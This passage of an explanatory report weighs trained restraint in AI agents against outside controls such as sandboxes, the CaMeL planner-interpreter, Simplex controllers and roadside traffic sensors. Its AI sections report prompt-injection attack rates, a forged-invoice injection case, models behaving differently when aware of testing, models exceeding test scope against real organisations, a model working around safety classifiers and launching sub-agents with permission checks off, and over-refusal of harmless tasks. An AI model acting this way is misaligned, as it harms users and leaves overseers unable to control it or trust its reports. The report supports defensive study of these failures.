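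Test results depend heavily on where the malicious text appears. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. An indirect attack arrives in an email, web page or file that the agent reads through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in August 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against its sister models Terra and Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the newer GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If those scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 29 in every 1,000 indirect attacks still succeed.

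The number of attempts matters just as much. An Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) from February 2026 covered attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a graphical desktop. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, that figure would have reached 99% within about 25 attempts. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

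Later Claude models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. That test ran in Anthropic's own software, so the result may not be due to training alone. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. On coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

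Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies because, as VentureBeat found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta test and disclose different things. A shared test gives a fairer comparison, and Gray Swan ran one with the companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Contestants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted every attack.

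TechRepublic points out that a success rate in a test differs from the chance of a breach in ordinary use. The everyday risk is lower because most documents contain no attack, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it to thousands of agents.

### Tendency or guarantee

Critics object that training produces a tendency, which nobody can check the way an inspector checks a door switch. It can also disappear between versions. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined an OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says an early variant, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests about evading screening, although comparable variants of earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every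 request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so in this case the safeguards outside the model made up for a lapse in training.

Trained judgement also depends on people giving the model accurate information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A network filter that blocked outside traffic would have worked whatever the models believed. In another set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs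 and affected real people and organisations. Both sets of tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so they relied unusually heavily on the models' own restraint.

A model that can recognise a test may behave well in it but not in ordinary use. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed". A review of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

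Defenders of training reply that an outside guarantee covers only the rules someone thought to write. Microsoft's agent was allowed to shut down virtual machines, so it needed the judgement not to do so while its safety checks were incomplete. This argument is good, and the payment example supports it, because no rule about the request alone can separate the two cases. The argument is much weaker for actions that a simple rule can identify, such as connecting to an unlisted address, because an attacker can search for the cases where a trained agent fails, even if they are rare.

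A developer can also improve every copy of a model at once by retraining it, as OpenAI did within weeks of SecureBio's first tests. But every copy also shares any remaining fault, as with the self-driving cars in Austin, Texas, that repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

The developers don't claim that training is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment alongside sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring, which can include reading a model's written reasoning. But these external measures are easier to maintain around a model that doesn't try to get past them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 system card, notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission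 checks to finish a task. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it launched sub-agents with their permission checks turned off.

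## The case for dividing the work between the two

Most engineers who build these systems would use both placements, giving each function to whichever performs it best. For example, a model would infer what its user wants, while a gateway would protect the passwords. This general position is hard to disagree with, but a company still has to decide which component's decision is final and where to spend its next euro. The useful versions include a rule for allocating functions, and control engineers have had one since at least 2001.

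### The Simplex architecture

That year the computer scientist Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes the Simplex architecture. In this design, a verified decision module switches between an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify and a simple controller that performs less well but has been verified. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the advanced one.

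Timing is the hard part, because a fast robot ten centimetres from a rack hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the collision. Engineers therefore distinguish admissible states, which break no safety limit, from a smaller set of recoverable states, R. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines R so that the simple controller can start from any state in R and will always keep the system in R.

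The module has to hand over while the system is still in R. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does this by predicting one step ahead. Let x′ be the state that the machine would reach after one more control period if the advanced controller's command went through:

- If x′ ∈ R, the command goes through.
- If x′ ∉ R, the simple controller takes over now.

The advanced controller may take any action from which the simple one could still recover a moment later. If the machine starts in R, every permitted command keeps it in R and every handover happens in R, so it never reaches an inadmissible state.

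### A braking example

Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for a rack at v = 2 m/s, and the simple controller only brakes, at a = 2 m/s². The robot needs v²/2a = 1 metre to stop, so its state is recoverable as long as its distance from the rack, d, is at least v²/2a. The module checks this every 0.1 seconds.

When the robot is 1.3 metres from the rack, the advanced controller's command is to hold speed. A tenth of a second later the robot would be 1.1 metres away and would need 1 metre to stop, so the module allows the command. At 1.1 metres, the same command would leave only 0.9 metres, so the module hands over control and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the rack. If the module had handed over one period later, full braking would not have prevented a collision.

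The module's decision depends on the proposal as well as the robot's position. If the advanced controller had proposed accelerating at 1 m/s² at the 1.3-metre mark, the robot would have ended up 1.095 metres away but needed 1.1025 metres to stop, so the module would have handed over control there. A common alternative, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to ignore the proposal and assume the worst. The module shrinks R by the most that the state could change in one period, and hands over control once the robot leaves the smaller set. This is easier to compute, but the robot brakes earlier than necessary.

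The module also has to return control to the advanced controller at some point. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* delays that switch until the system has settled under the simple controller.

The guarantee depends on how well the engineers know R, a limit that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also stresses. On an oily floor where the brakes can slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 metres to stop, so a handover at 1.1 metres comes too late. R is also valid only if the rack stands still. If a worker steps out half a metre ahead, the robot is immediately outside R and the guarantee no longer applies. A ceiling camera could warn the module before the worker steps out. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the simple controller and the module must both run in every control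 cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection.

Simplex divides work by how thoroughly people can verify each part rather than between an agent and its surroundings, since all three components can sit on the robot. By that rule, a bumper wired straight to the motors and a fence with a door switch belong in the same category, because both are simple enough to override the other controls.

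### Run-time assurance for aircraft

Before an aircraft flies, its makers normally show that each function will behave correctly. This design-time assurance is difficult for a complex function such as a neural network. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out an alternative called run-time assurance, in which a safety monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is malfunctioning or steering the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. ASTM International allows designers to use this method instead of design-time assurance or to combine the two.

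The recovery function can be very limited. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a predefined roll and pull. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought about how much engineers must prove. One requires heavy verification of the monitor, the decision logic and the safety controller as a condition of certifying an advanced controller that can't meet current standards. The other makes no assumptions about the backup controller's safety. The first school is closer to Sha's approach, in which engineers concentrate on the parts they can verify.

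### CaMeL, a counterpart for AI agents

An AI agent seldom has a safe manoeuvre to fall back on, but a program can usually block the agent's next step and leave everything as it was. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) built on this with a system called CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails, files or web pages. It writes a short Python program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values to the program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks which data each value came from, and checks each tool call against its policies before making it.

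This helps with the two payment requests that a gateway couldn't tell apart. When Ana asks for a summary of the week's post, the planning model writes a program that fetches the post, has it summarised and shows her the result. The white text on the forged invoice may fool the reading model, but the program contains no payment step, and the reading model can't add one. When Ana orders a payment, the program includes that step. The interpreter has an advantage over the gateway because the plan it enforces came only from Ana's words.

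If Ana writes "pay the attached invoice", the plan gives less protection because it now includes a payment step, and a forged invoice fits that step. CaMeL then relies on a policy about where the account number came from, and Ana has to confirm payments herself again.

### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues evaluated CaMeL on a version of the AgentDojo tests in which a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents. They switched off the data policies, so the figures show the effect of planning first.

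| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

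Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected the test. On the tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Most failures under CaMeL occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and some tasks needed a step that nobody could have foreseen. Stronger models generally predict more of the steps a task will need, so their completion rates fall less.

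With GPT-5.5, the protection lowered task completion by 13 points and stopped no attacks that the model wasn't already resisting. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this lack of added protection may reflect the attacks used in the test, since no model resisted every attack in Gray Swan's competition.

The data policies reduce task completion further. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and it completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. Even with the policies off, 239 of the 240 attacks that ran to completion failed, including all 141 that could have succeeded using only actions in the plan. The test covered only 16 tasks, run three times each, and Garby, Gordon and Sands have a rival system to promote. They also found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter, which is supposed to be the trustworthy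 component, loses track of where a value came from.

Their own agent runs on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs, and its planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of the 48 runs. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. An attacker who replaces the file gets paid, and no division of labour can prevent this because the user told the agent to follow the file.

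Other designs that enforce rules outside the model have reduced task completion less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the model's own resistance couldn't help. It observed no data theft, and enforcement lowered task completion by 8.6 points in a separate test. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps sensitive data out of the agent's reach and has a separate program carry out approved actions. Attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 0.6% of the time, down from 31.5%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%, but completion under attack rose from 47.2% to 56.6%, because a hijacked agent doesn't finish its user's work.

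Planning first works worst when the agent has to observe its environment before choosing an action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The average plan grew from about five tool calls to 41, with about 40 branches to cover what might appear on the screen. The agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance, and a deceptive page could still steer them into the wrong branch of the plan.

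### Anthropic's four parts

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, harness, tools and environment. It treats each as a possible point of oversight. The harness includes the model's instructions, such as a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. The environment is the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

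Anthropic trains the model and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they provide. Good training can't make up for an overly permissive tool, and even all the safeguards together are "not a guarantee". This guidance is more a list of places to look than a rule for dividing the work, because it doesn't include which part a customer should fix first.

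Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends containing the agent through its environment first, then steering the model. The company arrived at this rule partly through its own failures. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had nothing suspicious to notice because the instruction came from the user, but limits on network traffic and file access would have stopped the attack.

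In a second failure, data left one product through a destination on the approved list because the filter checked only where the traffic was going. Anthropic added a check inside the agent's virtual machine, because its own servers could not distinguish the product's requests from any other customer's. Controls on the environment still came first, but this one had to run where it could identify the product's requests.

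### When only one can have it

Advice to use both doesn't help someone with a fixed budget. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, then for GPT-4.1 in the table, CaMeL would prevent about 0.36 successful attacks per 1,000 tasks and leave about 400 more tasks unfinished. It would be worth having only if a successful attack did more than about 1,100 times the damage of an unfinished task. Ana's forged invoice cost €4,800, so CaMeL would be worth having for her if each unfinished task cost her less than about €4 of her time. It almost certainly wouldn't be worth having for an agent that can only read the calendar.

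Delay forces a similar choice, especially when a person does the checking. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. A sandbox cut the requests by 84%, which was probably safer than combining the sandbox with all the original requests. Tracking data can also reduce the need for approvals. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that did so needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than a basic agent, while completing as many tasks.

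Authority is the hardest of the three to share, because when two safeguards conflict, one has to override the other. Simplex lets the verified component decide, and NVIDIA's rule that the lower layer decides is similar. This works if that component has a safe action available and enough information to determine when to take it. A robot in an aisle can brake safely, but a car on a motorway may be in more danger if it brakes hard for a false warning from the roadside, so designers can't always give priority to the safeguard that signals a stop.

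### When another layer adds little

An extra layer adds little protection when an earlier one already stops the same harm, and it can make the system less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a restriction to close a gap in how CaMeL agents pass information to one another. With GPT-4.1, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 0.5% to zero, but it also cut the rate of completed tasks from 38.1% to 24.7%. The restriction may still be worthwhile against an attacker who targets the gap, since a general set of attacks understates what such an attacker could do.

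A second layer also adds little if it relies on the same evidence or the same computer as the first, because one fault can then defeat both. Ma and Schmid, by contrast, describe two controls that guard different things. Blocking an unauthorised email doesn't protect a secret that the agent has already passed to another agent, and hiding the secret doesn't stop an unauthorised payment.

Layers of protection can interfere with each other. The virtual machine that contained Anthropic's Cowork agent also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Administrators can now export the agent's logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

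## What roadside sensors add to a vehicle's own view, and what they cost

A camera on a lamp post adds protection only if it detects someone whom the approaching car would miss or detect too late. Supporters of roadside sensors think this happens often enough to justify equipping thousands of junctions. Sceptics reply that a car has to drive safely on roads without them, so a city would mostly be paying to detect the same people twice. Simulated crash tests, recordings from real intersections and two national programmes offer some evidence, though most of it concerns what sensors detect rather than how many people get hurt.

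### How a roadside detection reaches a car

Suppose a child is about to run out from between parked cars. A camera on a traffic light takes an image, and a roadside computer finds the child in it. The computer works out the child's position on a shared map, and a roadside unit broadcasts the position and the time. An approaching car checks that the sender is genuine, calculates where the child is relative to itself, and compares the result with its own sensor data. Its software then decides whether to brake.

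The comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the car's own position. If that estimate is off by a metre, the car will misplace the child by a metre, even when the camera was exactly right. Misplaced or late data can make the car drive worse.

Messages can travel by direct radio or over the mobile phone network. The U.S. Department of Transportation's V2X plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), favours direct radio for safety warnings because the delay is short. The phone network is better for information that has to travel further, such as news of a traffic jam.

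### Raw data, features and finished detections

A roadside unit can share its sensor data at three stages of processing. At the earliest stage, it sends raw camera images or LiDAR points, which the car can merge with its own data before it looks for objects. If the car's LiDAR has hit a cyclist's wheel and the roadside LiDAR has hit the same cyclist's shoulder, the combined points might be enough to identify a cyclist even if neither set is enough alone. The drawback is the volume of data, since a camera that takes ten full-HD colour images a second produces about 500 megabits per second before compression.

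Features are the numbers that a neural network computes partway between the image and its answer. They are smaller than raw data and can still preserve faint evidence like the points on the wheel. But the car can use them only if its network has been trained to use that format, which is hard to arrange when a city buys its sensors from one supplier and the cars come from dozens of makers.

A finished detection is an entry in a list, such as "pedestrian, this position, this speed". Twenty entries of 50 bytes each, sent ten times a second, need only 80 kilobits per second, about 6,000 times less than the uncompressed video. Any car that follows the message standard can read them. The Atlanta demonstration used messages of this type. However, the car receives only what the roadside computer has identified as an object, so if the computer misses a cyclist, the messages contain nothing about that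 cyclist.

Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, note that recent research mostly studies systems that share a perception model's intermediate features. The results may therefore be better than a city would get from equipment that broadcasts only finished detections.

### Crash tests with hidden pedestrians and cyclists

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has standard tests for automatic emergency braking. In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) ran some of these tests in a driving simulator. They placed 12 sensor units around one intersection, on lamp posts and traffic lights about 7 metres up, and compared each unit's view with the car's. In most tests the car's speed ranged from 20 to 60 km/h.

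The simulation counted a collision as prevented if a sensor detected the person in three consecutive images, taken a tenth of a second apart, while the car still had room to stop. It allowed 25 milliseconds for communication and processing. At 60 km/h a car travels 0.4 metres in that time and 3.3 metres between the first and third images, and it then needs 18 metres to brake. Under these assumptions the 25-millisecond delay matters very little, and the result depends mainly on how early a sensor gets a clear view of the person.

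Share of collisions avoided in each test:

| Test | Car alone | Best single roadside unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist crossing from behind a wall | about 33% | 100% |
| Pedestrian crossing from behind parked cars | about 66% | 100% |
| Cyclist riding ahead in the same lane | 100% | 100% |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | about 60% | up to 75% |
| Pedestrian walking ahead in the same lane | 100% | up to 60% |
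| Pedestrian crossing as the car turns | about 25% | up to 75% |
| Cyclist crossing as the car turns | 33% | up to 25% |

Because the wall hid the cyclist, the car detected the cyclist in only 5% of images, mostly just before the collision. At 60 km/h, the car first detected the cyclist about 1.5 seconds after the last moment when braking could have helped. Two of the roadside units had a clear view throughout and would have prevented every collision. When the cyclist was ahead in the same lane, nothing blocked the car's view, so it avoided every collision without the roadside units.

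A roadside unit's usefulness depended partly on where it pointed. In the test with parked cars, four of the 12 units faced the incoming roads and never detected the pedestrian for long enough to help. When the car was turning and a cyclist crossed its path, no single roadside unit did better than the car, and all 12 together only matched it. In a harder version of the cyclist test, no single sensor avoided more than 31% of collisions, but the 12 roadside units together avoided about 95%. A city that wants results like this may need several units at each junction, which multiplies the cost.

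These figures are close to a best case because every message arrives, the car brakes at full force in response to a roadside report, and the best unit was chosen from 12 after the results were known. Gamerdinger and colleagues required three consecutive detections to limit false alarms but didn't report how many remained. A car that brakes hard for every roadside report may sometimes do so when nobody is there.

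The car in these tests also doesn't slow down when something blocks its view. It needs 18 metres to brake from 60 km/h but only 2 metres from 20 km/h. An automated vehicle that slows beside a row of parked vans can avoid many of the same collisions without roadside equipment, though its journey takes longer. The 33% limit on onboard sensors therefore applies to the speeds tested, and a more cautious car would do better.

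### One roadside unit at a real intersection

Zhao and colleagues examined three driving datasets that researchers use to compare systems, two recorded on real roads and one simulated. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects present and falls when it reports objects that aren't there.

In the recordings from real intersections with one car and one roadside unit, the unit raised the score for detecting cars from 68.5 to 75.6. The other real collection has several connected vehicles and several roadside units. The scores originally reported for it, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and trucks, were 21.2 for one vehicle alone and 35.8 with shared data.

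A gain of 7 to 15 points is substantial, but it's hard to translate into safety because detecting a parked car 80 metres away counts as much as detecting one about to pull out. CarlaNCAP measures safety more directly by counting collisions, but all of them are simulated.

In the simulated collection, removing the roadside unit lowered the score by only 0.1 points, while removing all outside data lowered it by 6.4. The simulated roads were full of connected cars, which together already covered most of what the unit could see. About a quarter of the monitored area was visible only to the unit, but that quarter contained just 5.8% of the area that labelled objects occupied. Beyond 30 metres from the car, the unit's contribution rose to 1.2 points.

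Zhao and colleagues also used the simulated data to test what happens when one partner (another connected car or a roadside unit) sends bad data. Adding random noise to one partner's features lowered the score by 0.7 points. Discarding that partner's data gave a slightly lower score than keeping it. Two filters meant to screen out untrustworthy partners lowered the score far more than the noise did, by 13 and 21 points, because they mostly suppressed good data.

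That result is reassuring only for crowded roads, because it depended on the other partners' views outweighing the bad one. A car whose only partner is a roadside unit has no other partner to correct a bad view. The noise was also random, and Zhao and colleagues warn that noise designed to mislead the detector might do more harm.

### How the choice of data changes the answer

On one part of the real data, a roadside unit appeared to help much more when a car had no other connected vehicle in range, which matters for a city with few connected cars. The unit added 3.4 points in that case and 0.2 points when at least one other connected vehicle was in range.

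But the two groups of recordings also came from entirely different scenes and differed in how far away the objects were. Objects averaged 42 metres away in the group without other partners and 30 metres in the other, and a second viewpoint helps more with distant objects anyway. On a broader part of the data, the gains were 5.9 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 3.3. One scene in that broader data contributed to both groups, and the ratio there was 1.7, though each group had fewer than 80 moments of data from that scene.

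Zhao and colleagues conclude that the broader data support no more than a four-fold advantage. But in their own results, a more fully trained detector gained 3.8 points in one group and 0.5 in the other, a ratio of 7.6, or 3.9 if the gains are measured as percentage improvements. The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If it is seventeen to one, a road authority should put nearly all of its next hundred units where connected cars are rare, but at 1.7 to one it could reasonably give more weight to where crashes happen.

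The choice of what to count made an even bigger difference. In their first attempt on the larger real collection, Zhao and colleagues merged cars, trucks and pedestrians into one category and looked at a smaller area around the car. Sharing data added only 1.6 points, compared with the 14.6 that the collection's creators reported under its official rules. The two groups also trained their detectors differently, which explains part of the gap. But merging the categories hides the benefit too, because most of the objects are cars, which a detector finds fairly easily without shared data. In a later run under the official rules, the score was 64.8 for vehicles and 23.4 for pedestrians. An official who saw only the 1.6-point gain might cancel a project meant to protect pedestrians.

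Averages also don't show how often a car has a partner to share with. In one part of the data, the car had no partner within 70 metres in 27% of moments, and a roadside unit was in range in only 43%. In another part, a car lacked a partner in just seven of 1,253 moments. Researchers had deliberately equipped the vehicles and places in these recordings, so a car on an ordinary journey would have far fewer partners.

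### China's argument over smart roads

China has gone furthest in putting this equipment on public roads. Its government promotes "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which roadside sensors and city computing centres share data with cars. The alternative is "single-vehicle intelligence", in which the car relies on its own sensors and computer. Caixin's *How the Wheels Could Fall Off China's Road Connectivity Plan* (2024) describes a split between industry and government over whether the intelligence belongs mainly in the car or the road, and unresolved questions about who is liable when an automated car crashes on a smart road.

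Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua University engineer and a leading advocate of integration, considers it the next stage of single-vehicle intelligence, not a competitor to it, according to 东方财富网's Chinese news report *“车路云一体化”产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局* (2026). That is technically reasonable, since a car with good sensors can also use a roadside camera. But cities have limited budgets and carmakers have limited engineers, so resources used for one approach are not available for the other.

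Carmakers have so far spent mostly on the car. According to *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点* (郭, 2026), a report on a briefing by China's industry ministry, 70.5% of new passenger cars in the first part of 2026 had driver assistance that can steer and control speed together, and 34.2% had more advanced systems that follow a navigation route. These systems work on roads with no special equipment, so their spread weakens the case for roadside sensors at simple junctions, although they still can't see what is behind a wall.

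### What the 20 pilot cities have to show

In July 2024, China's industry ministry and four other government departments chose 20 cities for a pilot. Yicai reported at the time that China had more than 8,700 sets of roadside units. Two years later, 郭 reports, the pilot cities had installed over 60,000 sets of equipment and served over 100,000 vehicles. The two counts may not cover the same equipment, but the growth is large.

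China has more than 300 million cars, so 100,000 vehicles is well under 0.1% of them. If "over 100,000" means not much more than that, there are fewer than two vehicles for each set of equipment.

*2025车路云一体化年终总结* (拾元, 2025) is a trade-press review that gives results from individual cities, based on interviews with ten people, most of whom run the projects. In Wuxi, where the roadside equipment covers 5,000 kilometres of road, the head of the company involved credits it with raising road capacity at peak times by 17%. In Beijing, test cars that received advice on traffic-light timing got through about 50% more junctions without stopping. Beijing also worked with 15 carmakers to test emergency braking that uses roadside data, and reported a 100% success rate at avoiding obstacles, but the review doesn't give the number of trials.

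Most of these results concern traffic flow, and none compares the number of crashes before and after the sensors were installed. This fits how the projects work, since a camera that adjusts the traffic lights helps every driver, while a warning about a hidden cyclist helps only those whose cars can receive it. A city can also use its cameras to find dangerous junctions.

Roadside data may also not yet be good enough to control a car. Yao Danya, a Tsinghua professor whom 拾元 interviewed, points to a Chinese standard that requires roadside systems to locate vehicles to within half a metre and detect at least 99% of targets. Yao says that in practice weather and poor installation make the quality fluctuate, and the phone network responds too slowly when many vehicles request data at once. By Yao's account, many Chinese junctions fall well short of CarlaNCAP's assumption that accurate messages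 arrive within 25 milliseconds.

Carmakers are adopting roadside data cautiously. According to 东方财富网, 22 companies, including BYD, Xiaomi and Toyota, had joined the programme by October 2026, and 21 models were in testing. The companies planned to show roadside data in apps and on dashboards by the end of the year and to connect it to the driving system in 2027. Until then, the driver has to notice the message and react, as in Cleveland's buses.

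The government is still paying for larger trials. *一项国家重点研发计划落地长沙 助力“车路云一体化”发展* (王 and 彭, 2026) describes one that began in Changsha on 30 November 2026 and is planned to include around 10,000 vehicles with cooperative driver assistance and 1,000 self-driving ones, and to cover more than 55 million kilometres. A trial that large could measure how roadside data affects crashes and near misses if its organisers also track comparable cars without the data.

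### The price of a junction

Caixin puts the one-off cost of equipping an intersection at around half a million yuan (about $70,000), and reports that converting an existing one can cost more than a million yuan. These figures are unofficial, and the cost depends heavily on how many sensors the intersection needs.

A medium-sized pilot also costs tens of millions of yuan a year to run, the head of Shanghai's operating company told 拾元. Carmakers are reluctant to subscribe to the data and few drivers pay for it, so local governments cover most of the bill. Some cities have slowed or paused their projects. A market is possible, since the Shanghai company has contracts with two businesses and says its service covers more than 100,000 connected vehicles. That is as many as the ministry reports for all 20 cities, so either Shanghai accounts for most of the national total or the company and the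 ministry are counting different things.

A car's buyer pays for its onboard sensors once, and they work at every junction the car reaches. A roadside unit serves every equipped car that passes, so its cost per car is low at a busy junction and very high on a quiet road.

### The American plan

The United States has goals for V2X but doesn't require anyone to meet them. The U.S. Department of Transportation wants V2X equipment installed by 2028 on 20% of the National Highway System and at 25% of the junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas. By 2036 it wants the equipment on the whole highway system and at 85% of those junctions. Many of these installations would broadcast only the state of the traffic lights, which doesn't help a driver who can't see a pedestrian, though the 2036 goals include safety features for pedestrians and cyclists at most of the equipped city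 junctions.

The goals for cars are much less ambitious, with the department hoping that two carmakers will commit to compatible vehicles by the 2028 model year. An earlier proposal would have required radios in all new cars and light trucks, but the first Trump administration dropped the idea (Connecticut Public, 2024), and the department formally withdrew the proposal in November 2023. Without a requirement, carmakers and road agencies each have a reason to wait for the other to act, since radios and roadside units are of little use alone.

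A change of radio standard has made waiting to install roadside units look sensible. Cities that installed them early used DSRC radios, and the Federal Communications Commission requires all roadside units that use DSRC to shut down by 14 December 2026. Newer units use C-V2X, which comes from mobile phone technology and can't communicate with DSRC radios. A city that equipped its junctions a decade ago must therefore replace its radios or lose the service, though it can keep the cameras.

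The federal government continues to fund trials. The 2024 plan listed about $200 million in active grant-funded projects. *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, a September 2026 newsletter from the U.S. Department of Transportation, describes a test in poor visibility in which the equipment warned of possible red-light violations and detected pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. Full reports from the programme's three sites were still to come.

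The best-known American estimate of lives saved comes from the government's road safety agency, which calculated in 2017 that two V2X applications could save 987 to 1,366 lives a year once every vehicle had them. Both rely on messages between vehicles and need no roadside camera, so the estimate doesn't show how many lives roadside sensors would save. A pilot in Tampa is more relevant. It prevented an estimated 21 potential pedestrian crashes, but that figure relies on a calculation of what would have happened without the warnings.

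### How many cars can receive the warning

Zhao and colleagues cite only one measured share of connected cars, about 6% on one large road corridor. The share that can receive roadside warnings may be even lower, because a car that sends data to its maker over the phone network can count as connected but may be unable to receive such warnings.

Roadside sensors have an advantage over messages between cars while so few cars have radios. If 6% of cars have them, both cars meeting at a junction will be equipped in only about 1 in 280 encounters. With a roadside camera, only one car needs a radio, and the pedestrian or other driver doesn't have to carry anything.

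The low share of equipped cars still sharply reduces value for money. Suppose a junction's equipment costs 1 million yuan and lasts ten years, and that drivers there hit a hidden pedestrian once every two years. Suppose also that a warning would prevent two-thirds of those crashes when the car can receive it. With 6% of cars equipped, the equipment prevents one crash every 50 years, at 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per crash. With every car equipped, it prevents one every three years, at 300,000 yuan each. Upkeep would add to both figures.

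Paying 5 million yuan to prevent a crash may be worthwhile if such crashes often kill someone, but that figure assumes a crash every two years, and few junctions have that many. At a junction with one crash in 20 years, preventing it would cost 50 million yuan at today's share, and the city would probably save more people by installing a speed bump or removing the parking spaces that block the view.

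A city can get around the low share of vehicles with radios by equipping those it already controls. A bus may pass the same crosswalk dozens of times a day, and a transit authority can put a radio in every bus on the route. Cleveland did this on a small scale. For private cars, the case for roadside sensors is stronger at a few junctions with a bad safety record and a blocked view, if the sensors are aimed at where people actually step out.

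## How fast a warehouse robot can be stopped from outside and from inside

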